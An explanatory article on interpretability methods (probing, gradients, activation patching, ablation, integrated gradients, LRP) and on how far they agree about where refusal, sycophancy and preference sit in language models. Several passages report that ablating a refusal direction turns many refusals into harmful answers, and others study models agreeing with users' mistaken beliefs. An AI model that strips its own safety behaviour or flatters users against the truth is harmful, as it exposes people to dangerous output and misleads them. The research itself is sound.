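# Gradient Attribution, Causal Intervention and Probing: How Far They Agree on Where Refusal, Honesty and Preference Behavior Sit in Language Models

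## What it means to locate a behavior inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on large amounts of text, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests, answer truthfully and write the kind of answer people prefer. These behaviors arise from billions of numerical weights rather than from hand-written rules, and mechanistic interpretability studies how. One of its basic tasks is localization, which means finding the layers, units or weights that carry a particular behavior. Engineers could then monitor that part while the model runs, edit it, or check whether later training has damaged it.

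To locate a behavior inside a model, researchers can compute how sensitive the output is to each part, swap or delete parts and measure what changes, or train a small classifier to predict a property from the model's internal activity. On the same model and the same behavior, these methods often pick out different parts. Some of that disagreement is error, but much of the rest arises because the word "located" covers several claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

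### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position the model keeps a long vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). Both blocks take the vector as input and add something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of localization and steering methods, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

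*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the residual stream is a running sum, that vector is the total of what every block added, so it is reasonable to ask what any single part contributed.

An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position, takes a weighted mixture of the information there, and adds the result at the current position. Head counts grow quickly with model size, from 208 in Gemma-2-2B to 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B (Pandey, 2026, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*). An MLP block works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron's input weights determine how strongly it activates, and its output weights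 form the vector it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation.

The finest unit in common use is the weight row. Attention and MLP blocks both multiply vectors by weight matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one number of the output. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set single output numbers to zero by zeroing the corresponding row and its bias term. They call these rows "neurons", so the word may refer to different units in different papers. Researchers also study directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers in the residual stream. Here, "component" means a layer, a head, an MLP neuron, a weight row or a direction.

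### Turning a behavior into a number

Each method except the probe needs a metric, a single number that stands for the behavior. The usual metric for refusal is the logit gap, which is computed from the scores for the first token of the answer. It is the average score of a set of refusal-opening tokens minus the average score of a set of compliance-opening tokens. Chat models nearly always begin refusals with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here", so these scores show whether the model is more likely to refuse or comply.

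Papers differ in how they combine the scores within a set. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, use a log-sum-exp margin:

*G* = log Σ exp(refusal scores) − log Σ exp(compliance scores)

Log-sum-exp stays close to the highest score in each set, and Eswar and colleagues simply take the highest score. Averaging the scores instead can reverse the sign of the gap. Suppose three refusal tokens score 10, 2 and 0, and three compliance tokens score 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 4 and 5, so the gap is −1 and the model appears to lean toward compliance. The log-sum-exp margin is about 10.0 − 6.4 = +3.6, and the most likely of the six tokens is a refusal opener. An average is safe only if the set contains openers that the model uses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reduces the refusal set to "I" for Llama-3.1-8B, and to "I" and "As"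 for Qwen3-8B, and checks this shortcut on repeated answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The chosen tokens opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers.

Testing honesty requires a situation in which the truth conflicts with something else. Pandey studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Each prompt contains a trivia question, an answer the user believes, and a request to judge whether the user is correct. The user's answer is wrong in one version of the prompt and right in the other. The metric is either how often the model agrees or the score of the agreement tokens minus that of the disagreement tokens.

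Preference is harder to measure with one token, because people judge whole answers. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) takes pairs of answers that human raters marked as chosen and rejected, and computes log *p*(chosen | prompt) − log *p*(rejected | prompt) over the complete texts. This measure covers more of the behavior, but it also depends on length. Every further token adds a negative term, so length lowers an answer's log-probability regardless of its quality.

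A one-token metric leaves out everything after the first token. Foo and Lee tested how much this matters in audio language models, which attach a speech front end to a text model. Removing one direction lowered the refusal margin by 5.6 to 7.7 points in four models. It turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. Different starting margins may explain part of this spread. Ultravox started at 13.1 and DeSTA at 8.2, so a drop of that size could leave both still leaning toward refusal, though Foo and Lee measured the starting margins and the drops in separate runs. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judge's reading of the full text in 81% of 180 cases. Agreement was 97% where the margin exceeded 3 in either direction, and 70% among the outputs produced under ablation, whose margins lay near zero.

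A gap measured at the first generated token can also miss refusal evidence in reasoning models, because they write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that the MLP blocks in six such models added little refusal evidence a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but a great deal just before the first visible word of the answer.

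In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out another weakness of metrics built on a difference. An intervention that merely damages the model can make all its scores more alike, and the smaller gap can look like an effect on refusal. They advise checking each side of the difference separately. They still trust logit differences more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

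### Swapping and deleting components

Activation patching requires a matched pair of prompts: an original prompt that elicits the behavior, such as a harmful request, and a contrast prompt that differs in the feature under study, such as a harmless request of the same form. The researcher runs the model on the contrast prompt and stores its activations, runs it on the original prompt and records the metric, then runs the original prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by the stored value. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. Write *m*(original) for the metric on the original prompt. The effect of component *c* is

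*m*(original) − *m*(original, with *c* from contrast).

Suppose the gap is 6 on the harmful request and −4 on the harmless one, a difference of 10 points. If the patch lowers the gap from 6 to 1, this component accounts for 5 of those 10 points, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the whole difference).

The patch also works in reverse. The researcher puts the original value into the contrast run and measures

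*m*(contrast, with *c* from original) − *m*(contrast).

Here a large value means that inserting the component alone produces the behavior on a prompt that does not normally elicit it. Researchers call the forward version noising and the reverse version denoising. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses both to study sycophancy. Inserting activations from a plain question into a prompt that includes the user's opinion suppresses agreement with that opinion, and inserting activations from the prompt with the opinion induces agreement on the plain question.

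Noising and denoising can give opposite answers about the same component, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If a behavior needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, so noising finds both. Restoring only one has no effect, so denoising misses them. Real models often have redundant components, where A or B alone is enough. Restoring either one then brings the behavior back, so denoising finds both, but noising misses them because breaking one leaves the other working.

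Results also depend on the contrast prompt, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), when the contrast swapped the answer labels, the effect was near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. When the contrast paired a plain question with a deceptive one, which brings in a user's opinion, the effect began to rise around layer 12. Both curves are correct, but they locate different steps. Preference data already contains a pair to contrast, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score answers), patches between the preferred and the dispreferred completion.

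Ablation needs no contrast prompt. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, scores a component by the accuracy it costs to lose it:

accuracy(intact model) − accuracy(model with *c* set to 0 or to its mean).

Ablating a direction *r* of length 1 means subtracting from the activation *h* its part along *r*, which leaves *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*. Ablation is less precise than patching because it removes everything a component carries, including information about grammar or the language of the text. Setting a component to zero may also give it a value it never takes in normal use, so the damage can come partly from later layers receiving unusual input. Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

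The drawback of all these interventions is that they require many runs of the model. For *N* components and *P* prompt pairs, patching in one direction takes about *P* × (*N* + 2) runs. Each pair needs one run to store the contrast activations, one for the unpatched metric, and one for every component. Ablation takes about *P* × (*N* + 1). With 200 pairs, testing the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B takes just over a million runs. Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller, but going by its published dimensions it has about 1.4 million weight rows, and testing each row would take about 280 million runs. On models with 32 billion parameters or more, Pandey patched whole groups of heads at once instead of individual heads, putting a single head-by-head sweep at over 50 GPU-hours in one appendix and over 100 in another.

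Gradients measure how fast the metric changes as an activation or weight changes slightly. One backward pass computes them for all components at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gradient method that scores every connection in a model from two forward passes and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening components with gradients first, then intervening on those that score high.

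### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher runs the model on prompts with known labels, say harmful and harmless, records the activation *h* at some layer, and fits weights *w* and *b* so that

predicted probability of "harmful" = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes are cheap. One run per labeled prompt records the activations of every layer, and training the classifiers takes little beyond that. They involve no intervention, though, so a high score shows only that the information is present. Later layers may never use it.

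### Five claims

"Refusal is located in component *c*" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | Method that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The property can be predicted from *c*'s activation | Probe |
| Sensitive | A small change in *c* would change the metric | Gradient |
| Necessary | Removing *c* destroys the behavior | Ablation; contrast values patched into the original run |
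| Sufficient | Inserting *c* produces the behavior | Original values patched into the contrast run; adding a direction |
| Specific | Matched random components do not have the same effect | Any intervention, repeated on random controls |

Foo and Lee's work on Qwen2.5-Omni shows how much probing and ablation results can differ. They fitted a direction that separates harmful from harmless spoken requests at several of the model's 28 layers, and tested it on 238 pairs from held-out harm categories. The two kinds of request were almost perfectly separable at every language-model layer where they intervened, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Removing the direction changed the refusal margin by −0.10 at layer 8 and by −7.10 at layer 16, where the average margin fell from 6.85 to just below zero. A probe would have scored the two layers about equally, although ablation had about 70 times as much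 effect at layer 16. Adding the layer-16 direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24, which is evidence that the direction is sufficient to raise the margin.

Specificity is the weakest part of Foo and Lee's case. Random directions moved the refusal margin by at most 0.02, but this is weak evidence because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with anything the model uses. Directions fitted between two groups of harmless prompts moved the margin by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89. When Foo and Lee refitted the layer-16 direction with naturally worded harmless prompts instead of templated ones, the effect shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, so some of the original effect may reflect phrasing. They conclude that the refusal margin depends on these layers, but leave open where the model computes refusal.

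Weng and colleagues compared attention and MLP blocks in 18 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after safety and instruction training. In all 36 models, probes detected harmfulness better from the attention blocks than from the MLP blocks. But in all 18 trained models, the MLP blocks added more refusal evidence than the attention blocks in response to harmful prompts. A researcher would therefore place refusal in attention if they used only probes, but in the MLPs if they tracked the refusal tokens.

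Authors use "sufficient" and "specific" differently. For Heimersheim and Nanda, a component is sufficient if restoring it brings the behavior back while the rest of the model runs on the contrast prompt. Barez and colleagues set a harder test: they replace everything outside the component with reference values and measure what fraction of the metric remains. Eswar and colleagues call a set of weight rows sufficient when *zeroing* it makes the model refuse, and they expressly make no claim of necessity. To test specificity, Barez and colleagues compare the effect on the target behavior with effects on other behaviors. Eswar and colleagues instead use a layer-matched random control, which zeroes the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. If the control had worked equally well, only the choice of layers would have mattered.

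### Measuring agreement between methods

Suppose two methods have each given every component a score. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces the scores with ranks. With *n* components, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a component's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Both run from −1 to 1. They can disagree sharply when one component dwarfs the others, as is common in language models:

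| Component | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 95 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation between the two methods is 0.997, nearly all of it due to component 1, while the Spearman correlation is −0.14. A researcher can rely on either method to find the single most important component, but the two top-three lists have only that component in common.

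Top-*k* overlap is the number of components that appear in both top-*k* lists. Two random lists of *k* out of *N* components share *k*²/*N* on average, so an overlap means little without that baseline. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of length *k* share *s* components, their Jaccard overlap is *s*/(2*k* − *s*), which is lower than the shared fraction *s*/*k* unless the lists are identical or disjoint. Two random selections of 30% of all components have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.18.

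Two rankings can have a high Spearman correlation and still disagree completely at the top. Suppose two methods rank 1,000 components in the same order, except that the first ten and the next ten trade places. The Spearman correlation is 0.99999, but the top-10 overlap is zero. Pandey's figures show a milder version of this. He ranked heads by how much their output changes between two conditions, once for sycophancy and once for judging false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings correlate at 0.95 and share 13 of their top 15 heads, where chance would give about one. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, they correlate at 0.80 but share only 16 of their top 40, a Jaccard overlap of 0.25.

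It also matters whether a correlation is computed across components or across prompts, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Ye correlates gradient scores with ablation effects across the components of one model. Barez and colleagues define agreement across prompts for a fixed component, which tests whether the component's score rises and falls with its true effect as the prompt changes.

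A method's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Eswar and colleagues ranked the weight rows of Llama-3.1-8B by average activation, first with 8 text samples and then with 128, and the two rankings correlated at 0.994. When they deleted the 30% of rows that this method rated least important, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose to about 140,000. Integrated gradients, a gradient method, had a slightly less stable ranking (0.965), but deleting the 30% of rows it rated least important gave a perplexity of 98.

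## Gradient scores and what they estimate

Interventions take many runs, so most searches for components start from gradients, which need only one ordinary run of the model (a forward pass) and one backward pass.

The common gradient scores differ in what they multiply the gradient by and where they evaluate it. These two choices determine which intervention, if any, a score estimates.

### A small example

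Suppose a behavior involves four components, each with a single number as its activation, and the metric is

*M* = min(1, *a* + *b*) + 3*e*.

The fourth component, *c*, does not appear in the formula. In a model that refuses, *a* and *b* could be two attention heads that each detect a harmful request, with a cap on their combined signal. *e* could be a neuron that pushes toward refusal equally on every prompt, and *c* a neuron that responds to harmful requests but has no effect on later layers. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the capped sum to show how gradients and single perturbations can both miss inputs that matter.

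| Run | *a* | *b* | *c* | *e* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Patching only *a* or only *b* from the contrast run into the original run leaves *M* unchanged, because the other component alone keeps the sum at its cap. Patching either one from the original run into the contrast run raises *M* from 0.6 to 1.6. Replacing both in the original run lowers *M* by 1, which is the whole difference between the runs. Patching *e* has no effect in either direction, since its value is the same in both runs, but setting *e* to zero lowers *M* by 0.6.

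### Gradient magnitude

The simplest score is the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. Ye computes it from the training loss *L* as

*G* = average over batches of ‖∇*L*‖ / √*N*,

where ∇*L* is the gradient for the component's weights, ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and *N* is the number of weights. Dividing by √*N* turns the norm into a typical gradient per weight, so that a large MLP matrix does not outrank a small attention matrix on size alone. Ye takes the norm within each batch before averaging, so gradients that point in opposite directions on different batches do not cancel.

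In the example, suppose each activation is a weight times an input, with all inputs equal to 1 in the original run. The weight gradients are then 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and 3 for *e*. The cap makes the gradients for *a* and *b* 0, because a slight change in either one leaves the sum above 1. The score for *e* also depends on how its activation is split into weight and input, which is arbitrary. If *e* were a weight of 1 times an input of 0.2, its activation would be the same but its weight gradient would be 0.6.

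The activation gradient, ∇*M*(*h*) for a component with activation *h*, removes that dependence. Its values are again 0, 0, 0 and 3, so *e* still ranks first, although patching *e* has no effect.

A gradient is a slope, and an intervention moves a component some distance along it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments that grow into a final capital of 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂. The slopes show that the next dollar should go into *x*₂. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. The paper calls the slope a local attribution and the contribution a global one, and in this example they rank the two investments in opposite order.

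Gradient magnitude does not approximate any patching or ablation experiment, because it leaves out how far the experiment would move the component's activation and, when the activation is a vector, in which direction. A large gradient may point in a direction in which the activation never moves. Ye makes a similar point about gradient magnitude computed on weights, which measures sensitivity to parameter changes rather than contribution to the output, and found that it tracked ablation poorly on one of two simple tasks.

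Weight gradients can still be useful for ranking components. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) averages them over paraphrases of each prompt, so that effects of wording tend to cancel. It then finds the main directions these averages have in common within each layer's attention or MLP block. A component's score is the consistency of its block's gradients across prompts, multiplied by the share of those common directions that falls on the component. On twelve tasks in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the resulting rankings matched or beat those derived from patching estimates, without using contrast prompts. But no equation relates such a score to an intervention, so success on one task is weak evidence that the score will be reliable on another.

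### Gradient times a change in activation

Multiplying the gradient by the activation itself gives

∇*M*(*h*) · *h*.

This is a first-order estimate of how much *M* would fall if the component were set to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out. It assumes that the slope at *h* stays constant all the way to zero. In the example, *e* gets a score of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is exact because *M* is linear in *e*. The scores for *a* and *b* are 0, and zeroing either one alone would indeed leave *M* unchanged.

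Attribution patching replaces the activation with the difference between the two runs. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Write *h* for the component's activation in the original run, *h*′ for its activation in the contrast run, and δ = *h*′ − *h*. With everything else in the original run unchanged,

*M*(*h*′) = *M*(*h*) + ∇*M*(*h*) · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder.

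*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the term containing it measures how the slope changes along the way. Dropping everything after the first-order term and rearranging gives

*M*(*h*) − *M*(*h*′) ≈ ∇*M*(*h*) · (*h* − *h*′).

The left side is the effect of activation patching in the noising direction, where contrast values go into the original run. For denoising, the difference stays the same but the gradient comes from the contrast run:

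∇*M*(*h*′) · (*h* − *h*′).

In the example, the noising estimates are 0 for all four components. The denoising estimates are 1 for *a* and *b*, and 0 for *c* and *e*. Each estimate matches the true effect of patching that component alone.

Attribution patching takes far less computation than patching activations one at a time. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Patching each activation takes a separate forward pass, while attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass.

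The same method works for connections between components. An edge is the route from one component's output to a later component's input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) score each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. They call this edge attribution patching (EAP).

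Their paper also describes how first-order estimates fail completely when the metric is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the unpatched model's. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every component therefore scores zero, whatever patching it would do. The logit gap has no built-in minimum at the unpatched run.

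Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the next term of the expansion to detect and correct errors. Their reliability score is

|δᵀ*H*δ| / (2|∇*M*(*h*) · δ|).

A value near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding ½ δᵀ*H*δ to the estimate takes one more backward pass. If the metric curves smoothly, the remaining error then shrinks with the cube of the distance between the two activations instead of the square. For larger changes, they divide the change into *K* steps and correct the estimate at each one, which reduces the bound on the error by a factor of *K*². A single correction would not help with the capped sum, because the function is flat at the original run and its first and second derivatives there are both zero. Their analysis also assumes a smooth curve, so it doesn't cover the sharp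 corner that the cap creates.

Papers also differ in how they average these scores. Suppose patching a component raises the metric by 2 on half the prompt pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) averages signed scores, which would give this component a score of zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging, which would give it a score of 2.

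The same method name can refer to different formulas. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes "vanilla EAP" as activation times gradient, whereas Syed and colleagues multiply the gradient by the difference in activation between two runs. The component *e* scores 0.6 by the first formula and 0 by the second.

### Integrated gradients

A single slope fails when the function bends between the two runs. Integrated gradients (IG) uses the average slope along a path between them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to score the inputs of a network. For input *i*, with *x* as the actual input and *x*′ as the baseline,

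IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × average of ∂*M*/∂*xᵢ* over the points *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′), for α from 0 to 1.

All the inputs move together along this path. If we treat the four activations in the example as the inputs, *a* and *b* both rise from 0 to 1. Their sum reaches the cap halfway, so the slope for each is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Each gets a score of 0.5, while *c* and *e* get 0. The scores add up to 1, the full difference between the runs. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

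However, no single patch of *a* has an effect of 0.5. If only *a* moved along the path and everything else stayed at its original value, the average slope times the distance would exactly equal the effect of patching *a*, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Ancona and colleagues state this identity for setting one input to zero. Activation patching therefore gives the same result as averaging the slope over this whole path, while attribution patching uses only the slope at one end. IG averages the slope over a path on which the other components move too, so it divides the effect of changing everything at once among the components. It therefore measures something different from attribution patching and is not simply a more accurate version of it.

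IG can give no credit to a component that the behavior needs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3. IG assigns the entire change in output to *x*₁ because *x*₁ is the smaller value all along the path, but setting *x*₂ to zero would also reduce the output to zero. Another method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, assigns half of the change to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

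IG is provably the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Such proofs support IG over other ways of averaging gradients, but they don't justify the choice to average along a path.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend computing the average in 20 to 300 steps, and used as many as 1,000 on a translation model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted IG to the edges inside a language model and found five steps enough. In the example, five evenly spaced steps ending at the original run give *a* and *b* 0.4 each. The scores then add up to 0.8 instead of 1, and a shortfall like this suggests that the calculation needs more steps. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026),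 a study of refusal, takes each gradient at the middle of its step instead of the end, which is more accurate and requires no extra computation. Four such steps give exactly 0.5 each in the example.

The completeness check is less useful for components inside a transformer. Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, run the model on each blend, and multiply the average gradient by the difference in the component's activation between the two prompts. The embeddings change along a straight line, but the internal activations generally do not. Components also feed into one another, so adding up their scores would count some effects more than once.

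In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead learn a ranking through training. They repeatedly choose a random number of top-ranked components to keep, move the others toward their contrast values, and adjust the ranking to preserve the behavior. After one step, the expected scores equal a version of IG that weights some parts of the path more than others. Further training lets the ranking account for how components work in combination, but it takes thousands of steps in some experiments.

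### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the metric's value at the output and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to what they contributed. For a linear layer in which input *zᵢ* contributes *zᵢwᵢⱼ* to output *zⱼ*, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the rule as

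*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *Rⱼ* × *zᵢwᵢⱼ* / (*zⱼ* + ε·sign(*zⱼ*)),

where *R* is the relevance of a unit and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Ancona and colleagues proved that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is gradient times activation with one substitution. Wherever a signal *z* passes through a nonlinear function *f*, the backward pass uses the ratio *f*(*z*)/*z* in place of the slope *f*′(*z*). For a ReLU, a function that passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the ratio and the slope are equal. In a network with only ReLUs, LRP therefore gives the same estimate of the effect of zero ablation as gradient times activation. Most current language models use smoother functions, for which the ratio differs from the slope, so LRP no longer corresponds to a fixed intervention.

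The scores can also depend on how a programmer writes the model. For example, min(1, *a* + *b*) can be a single capped unit. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the unit's input is 2 and its output is 1, so the ratio is ½ and *a* and *b* each get a score of 0.5. The function can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), which gives the same output for every input. The ReLU's input is then −1 and its output is 0, so the ratio is 0 and the constant term gets the entire score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence a basic flaw of LRP, and gradients do not share it.

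Jafari and colleagues combine LRP with attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching or RelP, computes

ρ · (*h* − *h*′),

where ρ is the coefficient that LRP's backward pass produces in place of the gradient (the sign here follows the convention above). For transformers they treat attention weights as constants, along with the scaling factor in each normalization step. They also halve the signal where two branches multiply each other, so that the product does not count twice. These rules reduce noise, but they remove some real effects. With attention weights constant, a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends.

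RelP also has noising and denoising versions. Jafari and colleagues take the coefficient from the original run, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes it from the run that receives the patch in the denoising direction. With the cap as a single unit, *a* scores 0.5 in the noising version and 1 in the denoising one.

The following table lists the cost of each score for one prompt, or one prompt pair where the score needs a contrast.

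| Score | Passes | Signed? | Intervention it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | None |
| Activation gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes, but its magnitude is not | None of the swaps or deletions; only a very small nudge |
| Gradient × activation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Zero ablation |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Activation patching |
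| IG with *m* steps | About *m* forward, *m* backward | Yes | Changing everything together, with the total divided among components |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Zero ablation in networks with only ReLUs; otherwise none exactly |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Activation patching |

### Four causes of disagreement

The last column of the example's results gives the sum of the scores of *a* and *b* for the gradient methods, and for interventions it gives the actual effect of changing both. Mean ablation uses each component's average over the two runs.

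| Method | *a* | *b* | *c* | *e* | *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-gradient norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Activation gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching, noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, denoising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
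| Activation patching, denoising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IG, contrast run as baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IG, zero as baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| LRP, cap as one unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| LRP, cap written with a ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| RelP, noising, cap as one unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probe (AUROC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Most of the disagreements come from curvature, redundancy, the choice of baseline, or information that is present but unused. This excludes disagreements involving gradient magnitude, which does not estimate any of these interventions.

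Curvature makes a straight-line estimate miss the true effect. Patching *a* and *b* together has an actual effect of 1 in both directions, but attribution patching estimates 0 in one direction and 2 in the other. The same error can occur with a single component. If the original run had *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, replacing *a* with its contrast value would lower the output by 1, but the estimate is zero because the slope at *a* = 2 is zero. Kramár and colleagues find the same problem in language models when a head's attention weights are already close to 0 or 1, so that small changes barely move them. Running the actual patch removes this approximation error.

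Redundant components remain a problem even when the measurements are exact. Patching *a* alone in the original run has no effect, and neither does patching *b* alone, yet patching both accounts for the entire difference between the runs. No single list of scores can express this, because *a* and *b* would each need a score of 0 while their scores summed to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they study, the scores add up correctly for every subset of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. In Zhang and Wang's expansion, changing two components at once adds second-order terms linking them, which scores for individual components leave out. Testing every combination would capture these interactions, but as Arora and colleagues note, *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets.

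The choice of baseline explains the results for *e*. Replacing *e* with zero lowers the refusal score by 0.6, but replacing it with its contrast value or its average leaves the score unchanged. Both results are correct, because *e*'s constant push toward refusal helps keep the score high but doesn't help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The choice also affects *a* and *b*. Setting both to zero lowers the score by 1, but setting both to their averages doesn't change it, because 0.5 + 0.5 still reaches the cap.

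Unlike the other methods in the table, probes detect information that the model does not use. A probe on *c* distinguishes the two runs perfectly, as do probes on *a* and *b*, but no change to *c* can affect *M*. Probes can also miss a component that matters. The activation of *e* is identical in both runs, so a probe on it does no better than chance, although zeroing *e* removes more than a third of *M*.

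## How closely attribution patching matches activation patching

*Attribution Patching*, by Nanda, introduced attribution patching as a linear approximation to activation patching. Researchers test how good the approximation is by comparing both scores on the same prompts, since theory alone cannot settle it. Their results range from almost perfect agreement to no agreement. These results all come from simple tasks with short, fixed answers or from robot control, not from studies of refusal, honesty or preference.

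### Early measurements

Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on the connections inside a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, the notes that describe a function's arguments. Attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the patching effects (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52). The line of best fit had a low slope, 0.531, mainly because the correlation is weak. The slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, and that ratio is about 1.02, so the two sets of scores have nearly the same spread. Syed and colleagues took the slope as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are, but it doesn't establish that.

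Attribution patching did overestimate the effects of the outlying connections, though. As an activation moved gradually from its original value to its contrast value, the metric rose and then leveled off, so a straight line from the starting point overshot.

Even so, attribution scores recovered circuits well. These are the sets of components and connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand as performing a task. On two of three tasks, the scores did better than a slower search that patches connections directly. Recovering a circuit only requires its connections to score higher than the rest, so the scores can succeed while being wrong about the size of each effect. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-identified circuits are an imperfect standard.

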